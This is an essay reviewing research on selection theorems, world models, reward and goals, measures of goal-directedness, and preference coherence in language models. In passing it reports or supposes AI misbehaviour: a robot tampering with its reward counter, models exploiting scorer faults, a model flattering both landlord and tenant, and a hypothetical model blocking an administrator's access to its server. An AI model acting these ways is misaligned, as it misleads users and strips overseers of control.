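*Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* concludes that natural selection doesn't operate under principles of coherence. That is right about what selection favours directly. But selection can still produce consistent choices as a by-product when inconsistent ones lead to fewer offspring, as the evidence from flies suggests.

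### Theorems about what selection produces

*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed a research programme to work out mathematically which kinds of agent selection favours. A selection theorem describes the agents that evolution, training or economic competition will favour in a broad class of environments. It might concern an agent's parts, such as its goals and world model, how those parts interact, or how they relate to the physical system that contains them.

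Wentworth counts the coherence theorems as examples of selection theorems. Thornley's objection about completeness still applies to them, and Wentworth himself thinks that neither their assumptions nor their conclusions quite fit real agents. He suggests looking for better theorems by starting from what has evolved. For example, organisms that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and he asks whether this could become a general theorem about agents.

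A coherence theorem needs a way to count losses. *Understanding Selection Theorems* reinterprets the coherence theorem as a result about an environment that selects agents by their ability to maximise a resource. For traders the resource is money, and for McNamara's animals it is energy, but it is less obvious what a chatbot gains or loses besides its training score. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* suggests that Turner's results about power-seeking might lead to a substitute for money, since more power helps with most goals.

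### Recovering a model of the world from behaviour

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem about beliefs instead of preferences. Roughly, an agent that is competent at a wide enough range of tasks with several steps must have learned how its environment works. Their assumptions are as follows:

- The environment has finitely many states and the agent can always tell which one it is in. It has at least two actions to choose from, can get from any state to any other, and faces the same odds at all times.
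- The agent takes goals as instructions. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, it does at least 90 per cent as well as a perfect agent.
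- The agent doesn't choose at random.

They don't assume any axioms of rationality. The model they recover lists the probability of each possible outcome of each action in each state.

The method infers an agent's model of its environment from its choices between two bets. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70 per cent of the time, and we want to find that number from the robot's behaviour. We give it a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. It can press a left-hand button and then get the door to open at most r times in ten pushes, or it can press a right-hand button and then get the door to open more than r times in ten. If r is 6, the door has a 65 per cent chance of opening more than six times, so a competent robot presses the right-hand button. If r is 7, the door has a 62 per cent chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot presses the left-hand button. From the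 switch, we infer that the door typically opens seven times in ten. Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole model without anyone examining the robot's internal workings.

If P is a true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then for n greater than 1

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

When δ is 0.1, the estimate for the door is within about 0.22 of the truth at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks must therefore contain a more accurate model, though that model may still include little information about very rare events.

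The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that only needs to get the next step right. To open the door in one step, the robot needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect.

They also tested a version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption about competence. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model on average, and the model improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

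Two later papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe everything. Randomising makes the recovered model less accurate, but the agent must still learn how its environment works. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of tasks.

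Nayebi's proof also gives a way to calculate how much pressure a task exerts. Suppose an agent must choose between two bets and picks the worse one with probability w. The fraction of its achievable success that it loses is

w × (difference between the two chances of winning) ÷ (the better chance).

If an agent chooses between two bets with 90 and 10 per cent chances of success, always picking the worse one loses 89 per cent of the achievable success. An agent that may lose at most 5 per cent can pick it only about one time in eighteen. If the chances are 51 and 49 per cent, always picking the worse bet loses less than 4 per cent, so an agent held to the same limit can be wrong every time. Selection on performance therefore doesn't remove mistakes that reduce success only slightly, unless many of them add up. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions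 that its tasks never test.

### Does a world model bring goals with it?

Richens and colleagues relate their theorem to two familiar problems. Planning derives actions from an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and environment. Their method infers the environment from the agent's behaviour and goal. The experimenter supplies the goals, so the theorem presupposes them.

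An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour can't use the method this way, and faces the same difficulty as with the man under the tree. The theorem gives us reason to ascribe something like beliefs to a competent agent once we know what it is trying to do. Even these are beliefs in a limited sense. Richens and colleagues show that we can reconstruct a model from the agent's policy, but they don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan. Goldstein and Levinstein required a representation to influence what a system does, and our being able to reconstruct a model doesn't show that it has this influence.

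The theorem implies even less about preference coherence. When the robot chooses between the buttons, either result would satisfy its goal, so it only has to judge which result is more likely, never which is better. It could have circular preferences among its possible goals and still do each task perfectly when told to.

The agents in the theorem are goal-directed in that they bring about the outcome they are given and adjust their behavior as needed. But they do this for any goal in a large family, which is poor evidence that they have a lasting goal of their own. If an agent acquires such a goal, a world model makes it easier to pursue, since the same model can in principle support planning for any well-defined objective.

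### Reward and what a system wants

Reinforcement learning seems to provide the missing goal. The developers' scoring rule assigns a number to each result, much like a utility function, so one might expect a well-trained model to have a high score as its goal and therefore to have coherent preferences.

Turner argued in 2022 that training a network with reward doesn't necessarily make it seek reward. Reward is a number that the training program uses to decide how to change the network, and the network often doesn't receive it as information. The change strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded action, so the network will come to seek reward only if a representation of reward was already helping to guide its actions.

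Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point in training for each parcel it puts on the right shelf. Training strengthens the processing that leads to points, which involves reading labels and finding shelves. The robot may end up wanting parcels on shelves, or it may have only a set of good habits. It could earn more points by tampering with the counter, but if it never tries, training never strengthens the tendency to tamper.

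Biology has a similar gap between what selection favours and what an organism pursues. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial lights could show that they keep the light around them roughly constant, so that is the goal of the behaviour. But its function, the benefit for which natural selection favoured it, is probably something that normally goes with that level of light, such as avoiding predators. The plankton would still follow an artificial light if it led them towards a predator.

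One reply to Turner is that capable models differ from the robot because they may know a great deal about how developers train them. If such a model considers what the scorer will accept, and this sometimes earns a higher score than doing the task properly, training will strengthen that way of thinking. This reply holds only if the scoring has faults and the model exploits at least one of them. Another reply is that developers sometimes design a system to pursue reward, by having it predict its own reward and choose the actions with the highest prediction.

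Turner can accept both replies, since he only needs to show that training on reward doesn't guarantee a desire for it. His argument is much weaker as a prediction that models won't seek reward. But it means that developers can't learn a model's goal just by reading the scoring rule, and that a consistent rule doesn't necessarily produce a model with consistent preferences.

### Training for consistency

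Ordinary training penalises inconsistency only when the inconsistency lowers the score. Suppose a shopping assistant buys the egg in some runs and the album in others, and its users are equally happy with both. Both purchases earn the same reward, so training doesn't systematically favour either. If a series of swaps sometimes leaves the assistant with the egg minus a dollar, its score falls and training discourages those swaps, but it doesn't necessarily close the gap in the assistant's preferences.

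Long tasks do penalise one kind of incoherence, because an assistant that forgets its plan halfway through usually fails. But forgetting a plan is different from having inconsistent preferences.

Developers could also reward consistent preferences directly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a test that they think could provide such a reward. They take a statement describing an outcome and write seven versions, each more attractive than the last in one respect. They then repeatedly ask a model to choose between each version and a fixed alternative. A model with coherent preferences should choose each version at least as often as the one before it. A model fails the test if, for example, it chooses the fourth version half the time but the better fifth version only 48 per cent of the time.

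Their results suggest that this consistency doesn't come automatically with general capability. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models answered without reasoning first, the Mini version kept the right order in 54.1 per cent of comparisons and the larger standard version in 41.3 per cent. These models may differ in training as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A better experiment would test the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

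Ajayi and colleagues also point to recent work by Irpan and colleagues (2025) and Pres and colleagues (2026) that trains models to be consistent, to reduce flattery and make them harder to trick into breaking their rules. One way is to ask a question twice, once with a hint about what the user hopes to hear, and train the model to answer as it would have without the hint. This makes the model's answers consistent across one kind of change in wording, but it doesn't require the model to rank all possible outcomes, and a model could pass by giving the same bad answer both times. Ajayi and colleagues accept that coherence isn't enough for trust, since a model's values also have to be reasonable.

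Training of this sort is still the clearest case in which selection could favour preference coherence itself, because it creates situations that expose incoherence and penalises the model for it. But a model might learn only how to pass the test, for example by always choosing the statement with the larger number. To check for this, developers would need to test the model on kinds of choices they hadn't used in training.

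### Three pressures compared

Natural selection, gradient training and developers' choices among products differ in what they favour and in what they can change.

| Process | What it favours | What it can change | Inconsistencies it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Leaving more descendants in the usual environment | Whatever mutations happen to alter | Those that are rare, cheap or costly to fix |
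| Gradient training | Higher scores on the training tasks | All of a network's connections at once | Those that don't lower a score |
| Developers' choice | Better test results, lower costs and satisfied customers | Anything developers notice and know how to alter | Those that customers don't mind or can't see |

Natural selection is a weak force in any one generation. A standard result in population genetics is that a new mutation that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring still has about a 98 per cent chance of dying out through bad luck, even in a large population. The effects of selection accumulate over many generations, but people still make the choices Allais described.

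Gradient training is much faster than evolution, because it doesn't depend on chance mutations and can repeat a task thousands of times. It also usually adjusts the whole network to improve one score, so the network's parts succeed or fail together, as the genes in a body do. But developers often train a model in several stages, with different scores for being helpful, being harmless and solving problems. A habit strengthened in one stage may persist into the next and interfere with what the model learns there. Reinforcement learning is also limited by variation, as evolution is, since it can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces.

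Unlike evolution, developers can look ahead. They can design a money pump, try it on a model and repair any flaw it exposes before a customer loses money. They can also compare answers from separate conversations, which matters because competition for customers may favour inconsistency. Suppose a landlord and a tenant each ask a model who is right in their dispute over a deposit, and it agrees with both. Both are pleased and may renew their subscriptions, and only someone who compares the two conversations will find the contradiction.

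## How the fit of a goal description is measured

Researchers have to study the trained system to work out which goal, if any, training has produced, because a scoring rule doesn't settle this. Several groups have tried to quantify Dennett's test. Most compare a description that mentions a goal with one that doesn't, and calculate how much better the first predicts what the system does.

Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left end, and goes left in all ten trials. It may be seeking cheese, or it may just go left. Suppose also that, under each hypothesis, the mouse does what the hypothesis predicts with probability 0.9. Both hypotheses then give the ten trials a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so they fit equally well.

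We then move the cheese to the right end, and the mouse goes to it in all ten trials. "Seeks cheese" again gives these results a probability of 0.9¹⁰. "Goes left" gives each result only a 10 per cent chance, or 0.1¹⁰ for all ten. The odds now favour "seeks cheese" by 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion to one. If the mouse had kept going left, the odds would have favoured "goes left" by the same amount.

A thousand more trials with the cheese on the left would not have helped, because the two hypotheses agree about all of them.

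### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, apply this reasoning to whole families of hypotheses. In their terms, a device responds to its inputs by a rule, while an agent picks actions that serve a goal. We can describe any system either way. The observer works out how probable the behaviour is under each device description and takes an average, giving more weight to descriptions that seemed likelier beforehand. The observer then does the same for the agent descriptions. If agents and devices were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

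P(agent, given the behaviour) = A ÷ (A + D),

where A and D are the two averages.

Averaging matters because a large enough family will contain, for almost any behavior, a description that fits it perfectly. That description gets only a small share of the weight, so its fit adds little to the average. The method thus discounts made-up goals like the one Dennett gave his lectern.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agents head for one of the balloons by the quickest route, with some chance of a wrong move at each step. Their devices choose each move based only on the last move and whatever is directly in front of them. Even with this restriction, there are about 10¹⁴ possible rules. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each average, so a lower number means a better fit.

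| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to one in favour of an agent. The slow trip to the blue balloon also looks like an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and few devices would get there. Neither description is useful for the random path, because guessing each move at random would score 138.6. The path's 92 per cent probability of being a device means only that the agent description is the worse of the two.

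Another path heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. Agents with a single fixed goal fit it badly, scoring 92.1 against 64.5 for devices, where lower is better. When Orseau and colleagues let agents occasionally change goals, the agent score improved to 30.3. So whether the path counts as a device's or an agent's depends on which agents the observer thought to include.

Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their definition relative. In a more general version, the observer considers every description that a computer could run and gives shorter ones more weight. But a device description may contain a program that simulates agents. The device description of an agent is then longer than the agent description by at most the fixed length of that program, which limits how strongly the agent description can be favoured. They suggest also penalising descriptions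 that take a long time to run, which makes the problem much less serious.

This approach can treat a system as an agent even if it does no planning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game go, contains a network that picks strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of connection strengths, but "it wants to win at go" is very short. Hubinger and colleagues, who require an internal search, would not call that network an optimiser.

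### Bits of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

The utility function alone doesn't yield a prediction, because the system might pursue it well or badly. So for every achievable level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything else about the system. In a single decision, such a policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to

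exp(β × expected utility of the option).

The number β stands for competence. At 0 the policy chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The score uses whichever β predicts the system best:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of Σ [log p(d) − log(1/n)].

The sum covers the system's decisions. For each decision, p(d) is the probability the model gave to the option the system chose, and n is the number of options.

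Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can see it reaches it 80 per cent of the time. The best β makes the model predict exactly that, so in logarithms to base 2:

- the model's average score is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72
- the average score for guessing is log₂ 0.5 = −1
- MEG is −0.72 − (−1) = 0.28 bits

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and get 0.19 nats, which is the same as 0.28 bits. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always reaches the cheese scores 1 bit. The rule for the squares would also save 0.28 bits per dot in one of Dennett's pictures with 20 per cent of the dots flipped.

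A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for cheese here, because it finds the cheese only half the time and no value of β predicts its choices better than a coin toss. Placing the cheese at random serves the same purpose as moving it in the earlier illustration.

Doubling every utility leaves the MEG score unchanged, because the best β halves. A system scores 0 for anything it can't affect. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so ten two-way choices can score up to 10 bits. Raw scores from tasks of different sizes therefore aren't comparable. A mouse that reliably avoids cheese scores as highly as one that reliably finds it, although MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the avoider's score negative.

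If nobody knows the utility function, the observer considers a whole class of them and keeps the highest score. When the only thing that matters is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively just three to consider: it wants cheese, it wants to avoid cheese, or it doesn't care. For bigger problems, MacDermott and colleagues let a small neural network represent the utility function and search for the best one as follows:

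1. Start with a guess at β and at the utility function.
2. Work out how the model agent would behave, beginning with its last decision and reasoning backwards.
3. Compare the utility that the model agent expects with what the real system earns. If the real system earns more, raise β, and if it earns less, lower it.
4. Adjust the utility function too, in whatever direction improves the predictions.
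5. Repeat until the numbers settle.

When the utility function is known, the method skips step 4 and finds the best β. Otherwise, it may get stuck on a mediocre candidate, so its result is only a lower bound. In both cases, the researchers must be able to run other policies in the same environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour isn't enough.

MacDermott and colleagues tested this on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping on the cliff between them, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and at each size they scored a policy that was optimal for that task. The scores are in natural logarithms.

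| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the task gets easier, since succeeding at something easy is weaker evidence of trying, but the score for the best utility function stays high. With a larger goal, the policy still heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behavior better than the true reward does. Searching for the best utility function would therefore recover a narrower goal than the one the researchers set. In the one-square case, the search fell short, because it could in principle have found the true reward and scored at least 37.8.

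In another experiment, when the policy chose at random 10 per cent of the time, the true reward scored only 2.4, while the best utility function found scored 26.1. A likely reason is that the model agent rarely makes serious mistakes, whereas random mistakes are as common at the edge of a cliff as anywhere else. The agents in *Agents and Devices* also make mistakes regardless of the consequences, so they would probably have fitted better. The score therefore also depends on the kind of mistakes the observer thinks agents make.

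The researchers also proved that if an agent's decisions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week. Anyone looking for signs of a distant goal therefore doesn't have to wait a week to find them. But a high score for tomorrow doesn't show whether the agent cares about tomorrow for its own sake or only as a means to something later.

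### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper argues against definitions based only on what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

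Their own example is a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the cheese is in the right-hand one. When the mouse sets off in one direction, it ends up there 75 per cent of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. Its chances of getting the cheese are therefore:

- setting off right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7
- setting off left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

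Suppose the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. The two figures swap, so a mouse that wants the cheese should set off away from it. A mouse with a fixed habit of running towards where the cheese probably is will still set off to the right and usually miss the cheese.

The mouse needs a chance to find out that the ice has changed, perhaps over many trials. The experimenter changes one thing at a time, such as how slippery the ice is or where the cheese is placed, and records which changes alter how the mouse chooses. An algorithm then uses the pattern of responses to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm is correct under certain assumptions.

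Under this definition, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, a policy that no longer learns usually isn't an agent unless its training process is included. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This fits the argument from selection fairly well, but it places the goal partly outside the system that selection produced.

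A language model, by contrast, may adapt even after its weights are fixed. If an experimenter tells it that two buttons have swapped functions and it then presses the other one, it has adapted.

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this approach, object that it gives a yes-or-no answer when goal-directedness seems to be a matter of degree. They also object that the researcher must label some variables as mechanisms, which set how other variables behave. The same mouse can appear in a diagram with or without these labels, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the diagram that has them. They concede that MEG measures fit only in the conditions under which the system was acting. They suggest measuring fit again after changes like the ones Kenton and colleagues make, which might separate true goals from ones that merely happened to fit.

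### Looking for signs inside the network

The methods so far use behaviour alone. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a method that would also work on a large network, where calculating the best possible policy is infeasible. They ask whether a policy looks more like those that come from pursuing goals or those that don't, without specifying a particular goal.

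To get examples of both, they produce policies in three ways. One picks a policy at random. Another picks a reward function at random and finds a policy that does nearly as well as possible by it. The last does the same with a sparse reward function, which gives almost no reward except in a few places, so that a policy has to look far ahead to do well. They take two of these methods and train a classifier to tell the resulting policies apart. If there are equally many of each, and the classifier gives a policy a probability p of having come from the more goal-directed method, then

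goal-directedness = p ÷ (1 − p).

A policy with p = 0.9 therefore scores 9.

The first test used 10,000 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The clearest difference was that policies that scored as more goal-directed stayed in the same state less often. They also moved to states with more ways out. This matches Turner's result that, for most reward functions, the best policies tend to keep more options open.

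For language models, Xu and Rivera used LLaMA-2-7B, an older open model from Meta. They trained some copies on every word-piece in a set of maths solutions, as a stand-in for dense rewards, and others on one randomly chosen word-piece per solution, as a stand-in for sparse rewards. They then trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their internal activity. The classifier also worked on copies trained with a different set of maths problems, and it placed copies trained on ten word-pieces per solution between the two original groups.

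The classifier clearly detected a difference in training, but that difference may have little to do with goals. Learning from a distant reward requires a model to plan ahead in a way that learning from one random word-piece doesn't. The experiment is good evidence that different kinds of training leave detectable traces inside a network, but weak evidence that goal-directedness is one of them.

### How fully language models use their abilities

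Everything above has trouble with incompetence. A mouse that wants cheese but can't smell it will wander about and score near 0. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same point about language models, which may fail at a task because they lack the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

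goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In an invented example, stacking two blocks at random gives towers averaging 15 cm. A model measures blocks well enough to build towers of 17 cm but actually builds them to 16.5 cm, so it scores (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75. A less capable model that can build towers of only 16 cm scores 1 if it builds them to that height.

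The real blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one reading is off by about 0.8 cm, the average of four by about 0.4 cm and the average of sixteen by about 0.2 cm, so each extra reading improves the average by less. In the simplest task, the model had to find the two tallest blocks and stack them.

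Everitt and colleagues first gave each model the parts of a task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then used the errors it made there in 10,000 simulated attempts at the whole task, which gave them the result it should have got by using its abilities fully. There were four main tasks, with three, four or five blocks:

- building the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height;
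- dividing blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, and only stating the answer;
- doing the same but also building the towers, while 20 per cent of actions went wrong and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared;
- doing all of this without knowing the heights.

In March and April 2025, the researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask. Most didn't use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They appeared to fall short only on the two tasks with unknown heights, and the margins were too small to be certain that they did.

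The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer readings of a block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but took no more and built a poor pair of towers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed building instructions almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models when they also had to decide what to build.

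Models perform worse in longer conversations, which might have explained these results. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they organised the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the main cause. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

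The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when Everitt and colleagues made a tower fall partway through and watched whether the model rebuilt it. They take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Tests of eight models stacking imaginary blocks can't establish that, and the researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of areas. All eight models are also well behind today's, so the scores are useful mainly for demonstrating the method.

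A model can score low because it is pursuing a goal other than the one in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model with that habit will skimp on measurements. It is then less directed towards building tall towers but may be quite well directed towards finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues say that they measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt, so a goal that a model picked up in training would show up in their results only as unexplained slacking.

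Some proposals rely on human judgment instead. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose that evaluators rate a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, then average the ratings to decide how much oversight it needs. They say nobody has validated this proposal yet. Averaging seems a mistake, because a system with no stable objective could get 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else, and its average of 3.2 would put it in the second-highest of five levels.

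### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that any such score shows only how well a system fits the framework someone chose for describing it. Some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

MEG gives a mouse a score of 0 when nothing it does affects its utility. This happens when there is no cheese in the grid, so that a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. It also happens when the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score means a lack of evidence for a goal, not evidence that there isn't one. The remedy is to put the cheese back and watch the mouse again. The black hole causes more trouble for the formula Everitt and colleagues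 use, which would divide by zero because full use of the mouse's abilities would gain it nothing over random movement.

Rajcic and Søgaard base their objection to looking inside networks partly on an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, because many different arrangements of connections can serve the same goal. But the connection strengths fully determine what each network does, so they contain the information that the classifier failed to extract. Anyone could find out which task a network had learned by giving it a few points to sort. Sorting points into two groups is also a poor example of having a goal.

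They have a stronger point about cases with more than one mouse. If two mice in the grid compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends in turn on what the other expects from it. The calculations quickly become unmanageable. A researcher can avoid this by treating one mouse's habits as a fixed part of the other's surroundings, but this leaves out bluffing, which may be the most interesting thing the mice do. Still, something can be objective even if it is very hard to calculate, like next month's weather.

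The objection about which goal to ascribe is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, any food or anything yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a language model that blocks an administrator's access to the server it runs on. It might be protecting itself, protecting the server or trying to finish a job without interruption. Experiments can separate any two of these goals. We can dye the cheese blue, or give the model a server that holds nothing of its own, and compare the odds as before. But each experiment separates only the candidates somebody has thought of, and some other goal always fits the results so far, such as wanting cheese only in this particular grid. A preference for simple goals rules out the more contrived candidates, though what counts as simple depends on the language we use to describe them.

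The choice of variables causes the same difficulty at an earlier stage, and none of the measures removes it. Suppose one end of the corridor is always warmer, the mouse always goes to the warm end, and the cheese happens to be there 80 per cent of the time. A researcher who records only the cheese will get 0.28 bits and conclude that the mouse likes cheese but isn't very good at finding it. A researcher who also records the temperature will get a full bit for warmth. Both calculations are correct, but the first researcher can't discover the mistake from the score, because a mouse that was seeking cheese and found it 80 per cent of the time would have scored the same.

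Including too much is also a mistake. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a goal about its own actions, which is Shah's trivial utility function again. They avoid this by considering only goals about the actions' effects. That works in a grid, where everyone can agree on the squares. A language model's actions are the words it writes, so a score for goals about its text would be worthless, and someone has to decide which of the text's effects on the world to count.

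Once researchers have fixed the variables, the candidate goals, the rival descriptions and their assumptions about how agents make mistakes, anybody who repeats the calculation will get the same score, and what the mouse does can prove them wrong, so the scores are not a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score describes a relation between the mouse and those choices. A car's speed is also relative, since it depends on whether we measure it from the roadside or from another car. Physicists have a rule for converting one speed into the other, but nobody has a rule for converting a score for cheese into a score for warmth.

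Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put many agents together in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence than try to define the agents' goals. This would probably bring out behaviour that no grid with one mouse could. But whoever runs the simulation has to decide what the agents are persisting at before counting how often they persist, which again means choosing variables. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that the existing measures can be useful to people who state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

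## Whether language models' preferences form a consistent whole

Measures of goal-directedness usually compare a system with one utility function at a time. If a language model ranks two outcomes one way in one question and the opposite way in the next, no single function will fit it well, even if it looks purposeful within each conversation. Researchers look for such conflicts by having models make thousands of choices. Their findings are evidence for or against the argument from selection, which implies that the most capable models should have few circular preferences left.

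### A ranking of five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They drew the pairs from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers to get the probability that a model picks one state over the other.

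They then fitted a utility function that allows for some wavering. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the model picks x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ[ (μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ],

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability on the bell curve. Suppose a pay rise has an average utility of 2 and a parrot has 1, each with a spread of 0.5. The model should then pick the pay rise about 92 per cent of the time.

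The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models', and larger models had fewer circular preferences. If the choice between each pair of outcomes were random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. Larger models' utility for a gamble, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100, was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires.

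Mazeika and colleagues infer that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", and that the models aren't just parroting opinions. As evidence, they show that a simple classifier can predict a model's utilities from its internal activity.

Newer models also do well on this test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats it on seven of them, with separate rankings for religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back.

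A good fit shows that something in the model scores outcomes fairly consistently, but that something may not be a set of values. A model that always guessed what a typical helpful assistant would choose could rank outcomes just as consistently. The ranking can also be one that nobody would defend. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though they say it may deny this preference if asked outright.

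The experiment is weaker evidence about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues count a model as closer to complete if it chooses more decisively. But completeness permits indifference, so an indecisive model doesn't violate it, and requiring a model to answer "A" or "B" leaves no answer for outcomes it can't compare. Pooling the two orders also hides a kind of inconsistency, because a model that always picked the first option would look exactly indifferent between all 500 outcomes.

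A rate below 1 per cent could still leave many circles. Five hundred outcomes make about 20.7 million sets of three, so even if only one set in a thousand formed a circle, a swindler would have about 20,000 to exploit. Most sets drawn at random also contain outcomes of very different value, which are easy to rank, so a harder test would use outcomes of similar value.

### Seven steps up a ladder

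Ajayi and colleagues made such a test from the same outcomes. They used seven-step ladders, such as one running from a poor generator to an excellent one, with the original outcome as the fourth step. They also suggest using these ladders in training. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people reviewed them, and GPT-5.5 checked that each step was better than the one below. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

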